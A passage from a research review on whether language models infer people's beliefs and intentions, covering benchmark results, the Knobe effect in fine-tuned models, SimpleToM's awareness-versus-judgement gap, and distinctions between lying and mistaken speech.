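On ToMBench, reasoning raised belief scores by between 1.4 and 17.7 percentage points, but changed intention scores by no more than 1.5. These figures hardly support Gong and colleagues' claim that reasoning consistently helps with intention, since the gains are tiny and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with reasoning. On ToMATO, reasoning lowered the intention score in every pair. It also lowered belief scores, so the problem on that test is not limited to intention.

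Kim and colleagues' results on MMToM-QA show a similar gap. At a higher reasoning effort setting, o3-mini's score on belief questions rose from 71.6% to 97.1%, but its score on questions about what the person wanted rose only from 37.8% to 44.9%. o1 had the best score of any reasoning model on these goal questions, at 60.2%. With thought-tracing, the models often concluded that a person wanted an object she kept passing over, as GPT-4o did with Karen and the chips.

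The length of the stories may explain some of this gap. GPT-4o did almost as well on goals as on beliefs when Yi and colleagues' program kept a record of events for it. Kim and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters, so a model could not rely on knowing that people often look for snacks in a kitchen. Even so, near-perfect scores on beliefs did not come with comparable scores on goals. A newer model's success with false beliefs is therefore poor evidence that it has also become better at inferring intentions.

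### Training on the tests

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models using 3,200 questions about stories that involve beliefs. Most questions were in the style of HiToM, and the rest came from the ExploreToM dataset. The researchers trained some copies of the models by reinforcement learning, with one reward for laying out their reasoning in the right format and a larger one for a correct answer. They trained other copies by supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

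The smallest model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Before training, it got 23.8% of questions about fourth-level beliefs right. Reinforcement learning raised this to 85.8%, and training on answers alone raised it to 88.2%. GPT-4o scored 46.2%. The training questions went only as far as the third level, so the small model had not simply memorised the test answers.

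However, not all the models had learned to reason about beliefs in writing. Reinforcement learning greatly shortened the written reasoning of models with three billion parameters or fewer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The smallest models often just repeated the final answer where their reasoning should have been. Models with seven billion parameters kept writing at length, and one of them usually kept track of what each character had seen. Lu and colleagues removed the concluding sentence from this model's reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, which then did better than DeepSeek V3. The written steps therefore contained useful information about the stories.

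Lu and colleagues conclude that models can pass current tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mind. But a model that gives a short answer may still track beliefs internally, since people also answer the Sally-Anne question without reciting the steps. Another of the study's results is better evidence that the models learned something tied to the form of the stories. The researchers tested them on ExploreToM stories in their plain form and in a version rewritten as more natural narratives, with added detail that was meant to leave the answers unchanged. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model scored 93.3% on the plain stories and 72.6% on the rewritten ones. After training on answers alone, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 96.0% and 78.0%. Both still did better on the rewritten stories than before training, so part of what they had learned carried over.

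These results also make it harder to interpret the scores of commercial models. Pang and colleagues suspected that developers had trained newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks. Lu and colleagues show that such training would take little effort, though not that any company has done it. Their training used four graphics processors and 800 steps. It left the models' performance on school mathematics unchanged, so a tester who looked only at other abilities would not have noticed it.

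Test material can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending it, a problem called contamination. Ullman's stories have been public since February 2023, and so have papers that explain the right answers. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories for this reason, but kept Ullman's sequence of events. This guards against a model recalling the exact text, but the model could still have learned the pattern, including how to answer when a character wrote the false label himself. Trott and colleagues' 41-model study has a similar weakness. Its stories were new in 2023, but developers trained many of the models after that, and the study doesn't check for contamination. Some of the models' developers have published their training data, so other researchers could search it for the stories.

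Contamination does not easily explain which of the altered stories newer models fail. The models in de Haan and colleagues' study failed almost completely on the transparent containers and the cat "on" the box. Ullman published both in the same paper as the trusted friend and the phone call, so a model that had learned the answers from that paper should do well on all four. The familiar Sally-Anne story probably had a stronger influence, since it appears in far more text than Ullman's variations. None of these studies includes models released in 2026, so they don't show whether the newest ones still fail in this way. De Haan and colleagues' stories are now public too, so a fair test of those models would need new ones.

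## Whether models separate what was meant from what happened

The goal questions that newer models still do poorly on are about what a person wants, but intention is narrower than wanting. A person can want a rival to fall ill without doing anything about it. She can also give a friend a medicine she knows will make him sick without trying to make him sick. A test of intention has to separate what a person is trying to bring about from what she wants, what she expects and what actually happens.

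### Intention, desire and foresight

Cushman (2008) points out in *Crime and punishment* that researchers often study intentional action without defining it precisely. According to the standard philosophical definition he cites, an agent brings about an outcome intentionally if she desires and foresees it. A stricter definition adds that the outcome must come about in the way she planned. Suppose Grace hands her friend a poisoned coffee, but he drops the cup, slips on the wet floor and dies from the fall. She wanted and expected him to die, so his death meets the first definition, but it doesn't meet the stricter one because she planned for the poison to kill him.

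A person can foresee an outcome and want it without aiming at it. A dentist who dislikes a patient may know that the drill will hurt and look forward to it, yet he is drilling to treat the tooth. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition of intention, devised by Ward and colleagues, that handles such cases. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain regardless of what it did. The paper applies this to models' own behaviour. If GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance, but changes its advice when one is already on the way, by this definition it intended the user to call one.

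The same check works for characters in stories. The dentist wouldn't drill if the tooth were already sound, but he would still drill if the patient were already in pain, so he is trying to treat the tooth and the pain is a side effect. A thief who drugs a guard may not care about the guard's sleep in itself, but he wouldn't bother if the guard were already asleep, so he intends the sleep as a means. *MoCa* (2023), a test of models' causal and moral judgements, makes a similar distinction. Harm is a means if the agent needs it to produce the outcome, and a side effect if the action causes it but the outcome doesn't require it.

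The table applies these distinctions to Grace, who gives her friend something to eat or drink.

| Case | Does she want him to fall ill? | Does she expect it? | Is she trying to make him ill? | Does he fall ill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: she poisons him out of spite | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Means: she poisons him so that he misses a job interview | only for what it gets her | yes | yes | yes |
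| Side effect: she gives him a medicine that will cure him but make him sick first | no | yes | no | yes |
| Accident: she gives him poison, thinking it is sugar | no | no | no | yes |
| Failed attempt: she gives him sugar, thinking it is poison | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Idle wish: she hopes he falls ill, and gives him what she knows is sugar | yes | no | no | no |

Cushman wrote eight stories in which he varied belief, desire and outcome separately. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved.

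| Share of the variation in ratings explained by | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believed would happen | 62% | 50% |
| What the agent wanted to happen | 21% | 13% |
| What happened | 3% | 22% |

Belief mattered more than desire. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to feed a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you don't want to harm her. Merely hoping that a cake is poisonous, with no reason to think so, is not wrong in the same way. The wording of the question also mattered, since outcomes explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. A model that blames Jenny more when the hand is burned may therefore just be answering as people do.

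### The powder in the coffee

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction*, used a simpler design that independently varies what the agent believes and what happens. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, which uses a German translation of the task, describes one of the stories. Grace is visiting a chemical plant with a friend and puts a white powder in his coffee. The versions differ in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and in which it really is.

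| | The powder is sugar, and the friend is fine | The powder is poison, and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | neutral act | accidental harm |
| Grace believes it is poison | attempted harm | intentional harm |

Only the crossed cases, accidental and attempted harm, show whether someone is judging by the outcome or by Grace's state of mind. In the other two, both lead to the same verdict. Tsoi and Young (2018), in *Moral reasoning*, report that adults give more weight to belief than to outcome. Adults judge attempted harm as less permissible than accidental harm, even though nobody gets hurt in the attempt, and they often judge a failed attempt to be as wrong as a successful one.

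People usually think worse of someone who kills by accident than of someone who makes the same innocent choice and harms no one. Young (2011) notes that this could be because of the death itself or because Grace held a false belief, which may suggest that she was careless. So a model that mildly condemns accidental harm has not necessarily confused it with murder. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by making Grace's mistake reasonable, for instance by putting the poison in a tin labelled "sugar".

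The weight that people give to intention also depends on the kind of wrongdoing. Tsoi and Young describe stories in which someone serves peanuts to an allergic cousin, with or without knowing about the allergy, or sleeps with a long-lost sibling, with or without knowing who it is. Ignorance was a much better excuse for serving the peanuts than for the incest. A model could match people's judgements about poison but not about other subjects, or the reverse.

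These coffee stories vary what Grace believes, and readers have to infer what she is trying to do. That is easy, because someone who knowingly puts poison in a friend's coffee has no obvious purpose except to poison him. But the inference relies on the assumption about motives that Bennett warned about, and it doesn't distinguish aiming at harm from foreseeing it.

The four cases do expose some simple shortcuts. The table shows which versions of the story each rule would condemn.

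| Rule | Neutral act | Accidental harm | Attempted harm | Intentional harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn Grace if her friend dies | no | yes | no | yes |
| Condemn her if the story mentions poison | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Condemn her if a sentence states that she thinks the powder is poison | no | no | yes | yes |
| Condemn her if she is trying to poison her friend | no | no | yes | yes |

The last two rules give the same answers on the original stories, so those answers don't show which rule a model follows. A model that only looks for "she thinks it is poison" would pass.

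### When an outcome is evidence of intention

If a story leaves out what Grace believed, her friend's death is a good reason to suspect that she meant to kill him. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who put powder in a friend's coffee is a poisoner, that half of all poisoners succeed, and that one in 10,000 innocent people kills by accident. Out of a million such people, the 1,000 poisoners would cause 500 deaths and the 999,000 innocent people would cause about 100. Learning that the friend died therefore raises the probability that Grace meant to kill him from 0.1% to about 83%.

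Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, call this reasoning from outcome to mental state "backwards inference". It becomes a mistake when the reader already knows that Grace thought the powder was sugar, because the death is then no further evidence of her aim. Varshney (2026) claims that people still treat suffering as evidence of intention even then. That paper, *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts an existing psychological theory into mathematical form but doesn't test it.

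If a model calls an accident deliberate in a story that doesn't mention what the agent believed, it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from incomplete information. When the story says the agent thought the action was harmless, the same answer is much better evidence that the model confuses what someone meant with what happened.

### Means and side effects in generated dilemmas

Tests that vary belief and outcome independently seem to be much rarer for language models than for people. Researchers testing models have more often varied how harm comes about, such as whether it is a means or a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that this difference influences people's moral judgements by changing how intentional the harm seems.

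Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, created 50 scenarios with eight versions each, using GPT-4 to fill in templates. In one scenario, Noor is an architect who can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while. The versions differ in three ways:

- The harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect.
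- The harm depends on what Noor does, or it would happen anyway because of a city order.
- Noor renovates the park herself, or she fails to stop a colleague from doing it.

The researchers gave ten of the scenarios to 100 people, who rated whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. These scenarios involved only mild harms, because severe harms can hide other effects. The table gives the estimated differences in people's ratings, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

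| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus failing to act | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm to be more intentional and less permissible when it was a means to an end or when the agent could have avoided it, and so did GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Neither model clearly distinguished acting from failing to act, but this is not much of a failure, since people did not show the effect the researchers had predicted either. If anything, people found acting slightly more permissible than failing to act.

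Both models' ratings correlated positively with people's, more strongly for permissibility than for intention. Fränken and colleagues plot these correlations without giving figures in the text, but they report that the two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.63 for permissibility and 0.30 for intention. One model's ratings therefore account for about 40% of the variation in the other's on permissibility and 9% on intention. When asked about intention, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. Because answers that hardly vary limit how strong a correlation can be, the weak correlations may reflect reluctance to accuse someone as much as poor judgement.

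The intention ratings are hard to interpret. People's ratings depended most on whether the harm was avoidable. But a city order that would close the park anyway doesn't change what Noor is trying to achieve by renovating it. Raters may have been answering a broader question, such as how responsible Noor is for the harm. If models learned to answer that question the same way, they would agree with people without having identified her aim.

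Some of the stories also blur the distinction they are meant to test. In the version where the harm is supposed to be a means, one sentence begins "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities" and goes on to mention residents' disappointment. But their disappointment does nothing to improve the park. Noor would still renovate it if they didn't mind, so by Ward and colleagues' check their disappointment is a side effect. A model could rate this version as more intentional simply because it contains the words "as a means to". Removing those words while keeping the events the same would test for this.

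When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write a means version and a side-effect version of a story together, it could not reliably keep them apart, so they had to request each version separately and supervise that stage. Writing such a pair is harder than judging one, so GPT-4 may still have been able to recognise the difference, but the failure raises concerns about the quality of the stories.

A more recent test, *CORDA* (2026), instructs models to choose the greatest good and then presents dilemmas in which one death would save five people. Models followed the instruction more readily when they could save the five by pulling a lever than when they had to take one person's organs. In the lever case, the death of the person on the side track is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty, whereas the organ donor's death is part of the plan. This behaviour is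 consistent with sensitivity to intention, but the organ case is also more direct and gruesome. *CORDA* suggests that the models may rely on a trained reaction to anything that resembles harm. To separate these explanations, a tester would need pairs of stories in which the physical act is the same and only its purpose differs.

### The chairman and the environment

In a well-known experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe kept an agent's stated attitude the same and changed whether the side effect was good or bad. In one version, a company chairman approves a plan that will raise profits and also harm the environment, and says he cares only about profit. In the other, the plan helps the environment, and he says the same thing. In the first version, 82% of people said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while in the second, 77% said he did not intentionally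 help it. This difference is known as the Knobe effect, or side-effect effect.

Knobe's study had only 78 participants. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated it with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference, with 90.5% thinking the harm was intentional and 7.5% thinking the help was. But the effect may not appear everywhere or in every story. An Iranian study that used a variety of scenarios, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, did not find it.

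By the definition of intention used so far, the chairman intends neither outcome. He would approve the plan whether or not something else was going to harm the environment. So either most people are wrong to call the harm intentional, or the everyday word "intentionally" means something other than "trying to". Knobe's *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* defends a version of the second view, arguing that moral considerations are part of the basic ability people use to make sense of one another. Others think people read more into the chairman's attitude when the plan does harm, because going ahead despite known harm shows that he is willing to cause it, while going ahead with a plan that happens to help shows nothing comparable. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues say the debate is far from settled.

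Because of this disagreement, testers have no agreed correct answer. Calling the harm intentional matches most people's judgment, while calling it unintentional matches the strict definition. A model could give either answer while correctly identifying what the chairman is trying to do.

### The same effect in language models

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for this effect in open models before and after instruction tuning, which they call fine-tuning. They used 80 stories, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he intentionally caused their deaths. They collected 283 answers per story from each model.

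| Model | Pretrained: harmful and helpful | Gap | Fine-tuned: harmful and helpful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.59 and 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 and 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 3.61 and 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 and 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 4.76 and 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 and 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 4.83 and 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 and 3.76 | 6.07 |

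The gap between intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects was small in every pretrained model and much larger after fine-tuning. In an earlier study, people rated harmful side effects 7.62 on average and helpful ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. This is only a rough guide, because just 22 people took part and they read 20 of the 80 stories. Of the fine-tuned models in the table, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma comes closest to the human gap, but it rated both kinds of side effect as more intentional than people did. The three fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters rated helpful side effects above the middle of the scale, while people rated them slightly below it.

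Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect comes mainly from fine-tuning and not from a model's size. In support of this, the smallest models had no gap before fine-tuning and clear gaps of 1.70 (Llama) and 3.08 (Gemma) after it. But a pretrained model may give middling numbers because it cannot use a rating scale properly. This would be an auxiliary demand of the kind Hu and Frank studied, and it could hide an asymmetry that the model had already learned from human writing. Raimondi and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may amplify an existing asymmetry.

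Adding stories about an obvious murder and an obvious accident could test this. If a pretrained model rated both at about five, the lack of a gap in its side-effect ratings would not show what it had learned. If it rated the murder and the accident differently but still showed no gap on side effects, the conclusion would be much stronger. Such controls would also help with the fine-tuned models, because the existing stories do not show whether these models use what the agent knows. One story could be changed so that Bill has good reason to think his gadget is safe, which should change the answer. A model that still rated the deaths at nearly ten would be responding to the babies' deaths rather than to anything about Bill.

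Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the effect by altering the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes the result to the next. The researchers ran the same story through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's numbers with the pretrained model's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers process them. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing the numbers at the most effective layer reduced the gap to zero in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

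They interpret this as evidence that a specific set of middle and late layers holds the bias. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that the fine-tuned layers after the replacement do not produce the gap on their own, but depend on something that fine-tuning changed earlier. The numbers at any layer contain the results of all the earlier layers, so each replacement also undoes the effect of fine-tuning in those layers. A replacement at the very last layer would close the gap almost regardless of where the gap came from.

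A gap of zero could also mean that the replacement had damaged the model. To check for this, the researchers gave the altered models four general tests and found that average scores fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. But some of Mistral's individual scores changed much more. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, while its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 53% to 59%. The new scores are close to the pretrained model's 43% and 59%. In Mistral, at least, the replacement seems to have undone much of the fine-tuning as well as removing the gap.

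### Altering the powder story

Few studies appear to have used Ullman's method of making small changes to familiar stories to test models' grasp of intention. The closest may be two sets of faux pas stories. Strachan and colleagues varied the hints about what a speaker knew, and Shapira and colleagues varied whether a remark was harmful. Neither set tests whether a model can work out from the scene what someone believes and then judge what she was trying to do.

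The coffee story can be adapted for this purpose by leaving out Grace's belief and letting the reader infer it from the container and the label. People seem to infer such beliefs without being asked. Young and Saxe (2009) found that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds responded more strongly when readers learned a morally important fact, such as that a powder was toxic, than when they learned an unimportant one.

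In each version below, Grace's friend asks for sugar in his coffee. Grace takes a spoonful of powder from a container next to the coffee machine and puts it in his cup. The powder is poison, and he dies.

| Container and label | What Grace should think it is | Was she trying to poison him? |
|---|---|---|
| An opaque tin labelled "sugar" | sugar | no |
| A glass jar labelled "sugar"; the poison is white | sugar | no |
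| A glass jar labelled "sugar"; the poison is bright blue, and Grace knows that the plant's poison is the only blue powder there | poison | yes |
| An opaque tin labelled "poison", which she reads | poison | yes |
| An opaque tin labelled "poison" in a script she cannot read | sugar | no |

A glass jar by itself doesn't change the right answer, because white poison looks like sugar through glass. Making the poison blue as well does change it, because Grace can see that it isn't sugar. An unreadable label changes the answer in the other direction, since the label was her only way of knowing about the poison. Her action and her friend's death are the same in all five versions, so a model that judges by the outcome will give the same verdict each time.

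The tester would ask, in separate chats, what Grace thinks the powder is and whether she was trying to poison her friend. Each cell gives the answer about her belief, then the one about her aim. The third and fifth versions are the most revealing.

| How the model answers | Blue poison in a glass jar | Label she cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| It works out what Grace can see and read, and judges her aim from that | poison, yes | sugar, no |
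| It assumes that she believes the label, and judges her aim from that | sugar, no | poison, yes |
| It gets her belief right but judges her aim by the death | poison, yes | sugar, yes |
| It gets her belief right but assumes that friends don't poison each other | poison, no | sugar, no |

The model in the second row gets both questions about Grace's aim wrong, although its answers follow from the belief it wrongly attributes to her. Davinci-003 made the same mistake about the bag of popcorn. A tester who asked only about Grace's aim would wrongly conclude that the model could not connect beliefs with intentions. The altered belief stories bear on intention mainly because a model that misses what someone can see will misjudge what she is trying to do, even if it understands the difference between an accident and an attack.

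With enough stories, a tester could measure how closely a model's judgements of intention follow the beliefs it attributes. Suppose a model reads 100 stories that all end in a death, and in 60 of them it answers that the agent thought the powder was poison. If it also answers that she was trying to kill in 57 of those 60 and in only two of the other 40, the two judgements are closely connected. If it gives that answer in 50 of the 60 and 33 of the 40, about 83% of each group, the attributed belief makes no difference.

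A close match could still come from a single cue, such as the word "blue", that prompts both answers. To check for this, the tester could add that Grace is colour-blind and mistakes the blue powder for sugar. This changes only her belief, not the jar, the label or the death. A model whose judgement depends on her belief should now answer that she wasn't trying to poison him.

Two more versions would complete the test. In one, the blue powder is coloured sugar, but Grace has good reason to think it is poison. Her friend is unharmed, and the right answer is that she was still trying to poison him. In the other, Grace knows that her friend has swallowed a dangerous chemical and that the blue powder is an antidote that will make him violently sick before he recovers. She expects him to be sick but isn't trying to make him sick, so a model that treats every foreseen harm as intended will get this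 version wrong.

Testers should give the stories to people first, since people also failed two of Ullman's alterations. They should also ask what Grace was "trying" to do, because the chairman experiment shows that people may call even a side effect "intentional".

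## Whether models use attributed beliefs and intentions when they judge harm and deception

A model can correctly answer that Grace thought the powder was sugar and still condemn her for poisoning her friend. Saying what someone believes is a different task from using that belief to predict or judge what she does. People usually do both consistently, so a tester who gets a sensible answer about a person's beliefs rarely checks whether the model also uses those beliefs in its predictions and judgments.

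### Awareness, behaviour and judgement

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, checked this by asking three questions about each of 1,147 very short stories. The first sentence of a story gives a fact that the main character has no way of knowing, and the second describes what she does. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the reader has to realise that Mary can't look inside the can. The questions are:

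- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, set in places such as shops, hospitals and schools, and the researchers kept only those that all three human checkers approved. Guessing would get half of each kind of question right.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
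|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025 and the newest model in the study, got 1.5% of the awareness questions and 60% of the judgement questions wrong. So in at least 58% of the stories, it answered that the character did not know the crucial fact but still called her behaviour unreasonable. Llama got only 10% of the judgement questions right, much worse than guessing, so it consistently judged people like Mary by facts that only the reader knows. Reasoning models did better overall, but o1 scored far below the earlier o1-preview on both behaviour and judgement.

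The word "reasonable" might explain the low scores, because buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome even for someone who couldn't have known about the mould. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, including asking whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, but GPT-4o, Llama and Claude never got more than 30% right. Most models also did badly on the question about what Mary will do, which doesn't use the word "reasonable". People who answered the questions for a sample of 50 stories were much more consistent across the three kinds of question.

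The awareness scores probably overstate how well models track what a character knows, however. The character never knows the fact, so a model that always answers "no" gets 100%. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 91.8% on these questions, while the version with three billion scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better, and answering "no" by default would explain its score. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the truth because a model can predict her behaviour from the facts alone. But such stories would be a useful control here, like the true-belief versions of the Sally-Anne task. If Mary had opened the can first, a model that always answers "no" would be wrong about whether she knew of the mould.

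### A coworker who could not have known

In another story, William has a large, infected spider bite on his lower stomach. A coworker invites him to join the company's beach volleyball tournament. The judgement question adds that the coworker expected William to accept enthusiastically and did not suggest that he see a doctor.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the coworker's behaviour was not reasonable. Gu and colleagues then told it to reason step by step and to think carefully about what each person knew. Claude wrote that it was unclear from the story whether the coworker knew about the bite. It considered what would be reasonable in either case and still blamed him, "regardless of awareness of the specific issue".

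When the researchers had asked directly whether the coworker was likely to know, Claude had correctly answered that he wasn't. They then added that question and answer to the prompt, before the question about his behaviour. This time Claude judged his behaviour reasonable, because he was simply inviting a colleague to a company event and had no reason to mention a doctor. Claude could already tell that the coworker was unlikely to know, but this affected its verdict only when the prompt included the answer.

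One could defend Claude's first verdict by saying that it is presumptuous to expect enthusiasm from any colleague. A tester could check whether this explains the verdict by deleting the spider bite from the story. The coworker's knowledge and aims would stay the same, so a model judging him by either should give the same verdict. If Claude then called him reasonable, it must have counted the bite against him the first time.

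Gu and colleagues imagine an AI judge making this mistake about a woman whose husband dies from contaminated carrots she packed for his lunch. Courts often consider whether a defendant had a "guilty mind", but this judge would treat the accident as if she had known about the contamination.

### What prompting recovered

The researchers tried several ways to get models to use their own earlier inferences. The table shows the share of judgement questions that each of three models got right.

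| Added to the question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state | 14.9% | 9.9% | 27.1% |
| "Think step by step" | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| The model's own answer about awareness | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| "Think step by step", and think about what each person is aware of | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
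| Both of the last two | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

A general instruction made almost no difference, and reasoning without a hint left all three models below chance. GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows why. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the model must predict what her neighbour will do. GPT-4o predicted that he would alert animal control because his main concern would be safety, but its reasoning didn't address how he could know about the snake. With the hint about awareness, it answered correctly that he would offer to help her carry the box.

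Predictions of behaviour were easier to fix. Giving the model its own answer about awareness was enough to raise accuracy from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, from 58.2% to 89.5% for Llama, and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude.

Gu and colleagues conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it reliably without very specific guidance. The high scores in the last row support the claim that models have the knowledge, but the hint may instead have made them more lenient, which would also raise their scores because the behaviour is reasonable in every story. Researchers could rule this out with a story in which Mary opens the can, sees the mould, closes it again and gives it to a neighbour. A model that takes into account that Mary knows about the mould should judge her behaviour unreasonable, with or without the hint.

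Accuracy also varied with the type of story. Models predicted behaviour best in stories about health products, which Gu and colleagues tentatively attribute to safety training. The judgements of GPT-4o, Llama and Claude were best, though still poor, in stories about the contents of opaque containers. Those stories resemble the published Smarties task, so familiarity may have helped.

### Predicting a move and responding to it

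Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they test only whether a model can predict what others do. They call this ability *literal* theory of mind, and they use *functional* theory of mind to mean adapting one's own behaviour to the other person. In their terms, even the question of whether Mary will pay for the chips tests literal theory of mind, because the model doesn't have to act on its prediction.

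In their main experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays Rock, the best strategy is to keep playing Paper, which earns 1 point per round. The researchers measured a model's *regret*, the difference between what the best strategy would have earned and what the model earned. A player that picks moves at random averages 0 points per round, so its average regret is 1 per round.

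They also asked the models to predict the opponent's next move and calculated what the regret would have been if the model had played the winning response to each prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion parameters | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
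| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted 92% of the opponent's moves but played little better than chance. Mixtral's regret was 0.64 even when it received its own prediction before each move. Llama 3 did better, but its regret was still 0.24 when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move. That was three times the regret of the simple program, which had to learn the game from scratch.

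By contrast, the distilled model, a smaller one trained on R1's output, played almost perfectly but predicted much worse than the others. Against an opponent that reacted to previous moves, however, its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability guarantees the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch a "knowing-doing gap".

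It is doubtful that the models knew much about their opponent. They predicted its moves best when they only had to continue a written record of the game, and any system that continues patterns will write "Rock" after a long series of Rocks. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers put the same request as a question, and to 33.5%, about the rate expected from guessing among three moves, when they also asked it to reason first. So the gap may be between continuing a text and making a decision, and the models may not understand the opponent in either case. The opponent is also a fixed rule, so it has no beliefs or intentions to understand.

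Riemer and colleagues answer several objections. One is that playing all three moves equally often is the textbook solution to the game because no opponent can exploit it. They reply that this is right against a perfect opponent but wastes an easy win against a predictable one, and that models mostly deal with people, who are far from perfect. They accept that, for some uses, prediction is enough when a person will make the decision, but point out that people usually want a recommendation too. They also concede that training on the game would easily fix the models' play, but say that companies don't retrain a model for each user.

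### What separates a lie from a mistake

Judging whether a speaker is being deceptive requires considering both what she believes and what she is trying to do. To deceive someone is to try to give him a false belief. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, which follows Wimmer and Perner, a deceiver has to understand that people can have false beliefs, because the other person's false belief is a step towards her goal.

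Suppose Ben asks Ruth where the chocolate is, and she answers, "It's in the cupboard."

| What Ruth is doing | Where the chocolate is | Where she thinks it is | What she wants Ben to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | in the drawer | in the drawer | that it is in the cupboard, so that she can eat it herself |
| Making a mistake | in the drawer | in the cupboard | that it is in the cupboard, so that he can find it |
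| Joking | Ben has just eaten it | Ben has just eaten it | nothing false; she expects him to laugh |
| Telling a white lie | in the drawer, as his birthday present | in the drawer | that it is in the cupboard, so that the present is a surprise |
| Double-bluffing | in the cupboard | in the cupboard | that it is in the drawer, because she expects him to think she is lying |

Ruth says the same words in every case. A model that labels every false statement a lie would wrongly include her mistakes and jokes, and would miss the double bluff, in which she deceives Ben by telling the truth. The lie and the white lie differ only in why she wants him to look in the wrong place.

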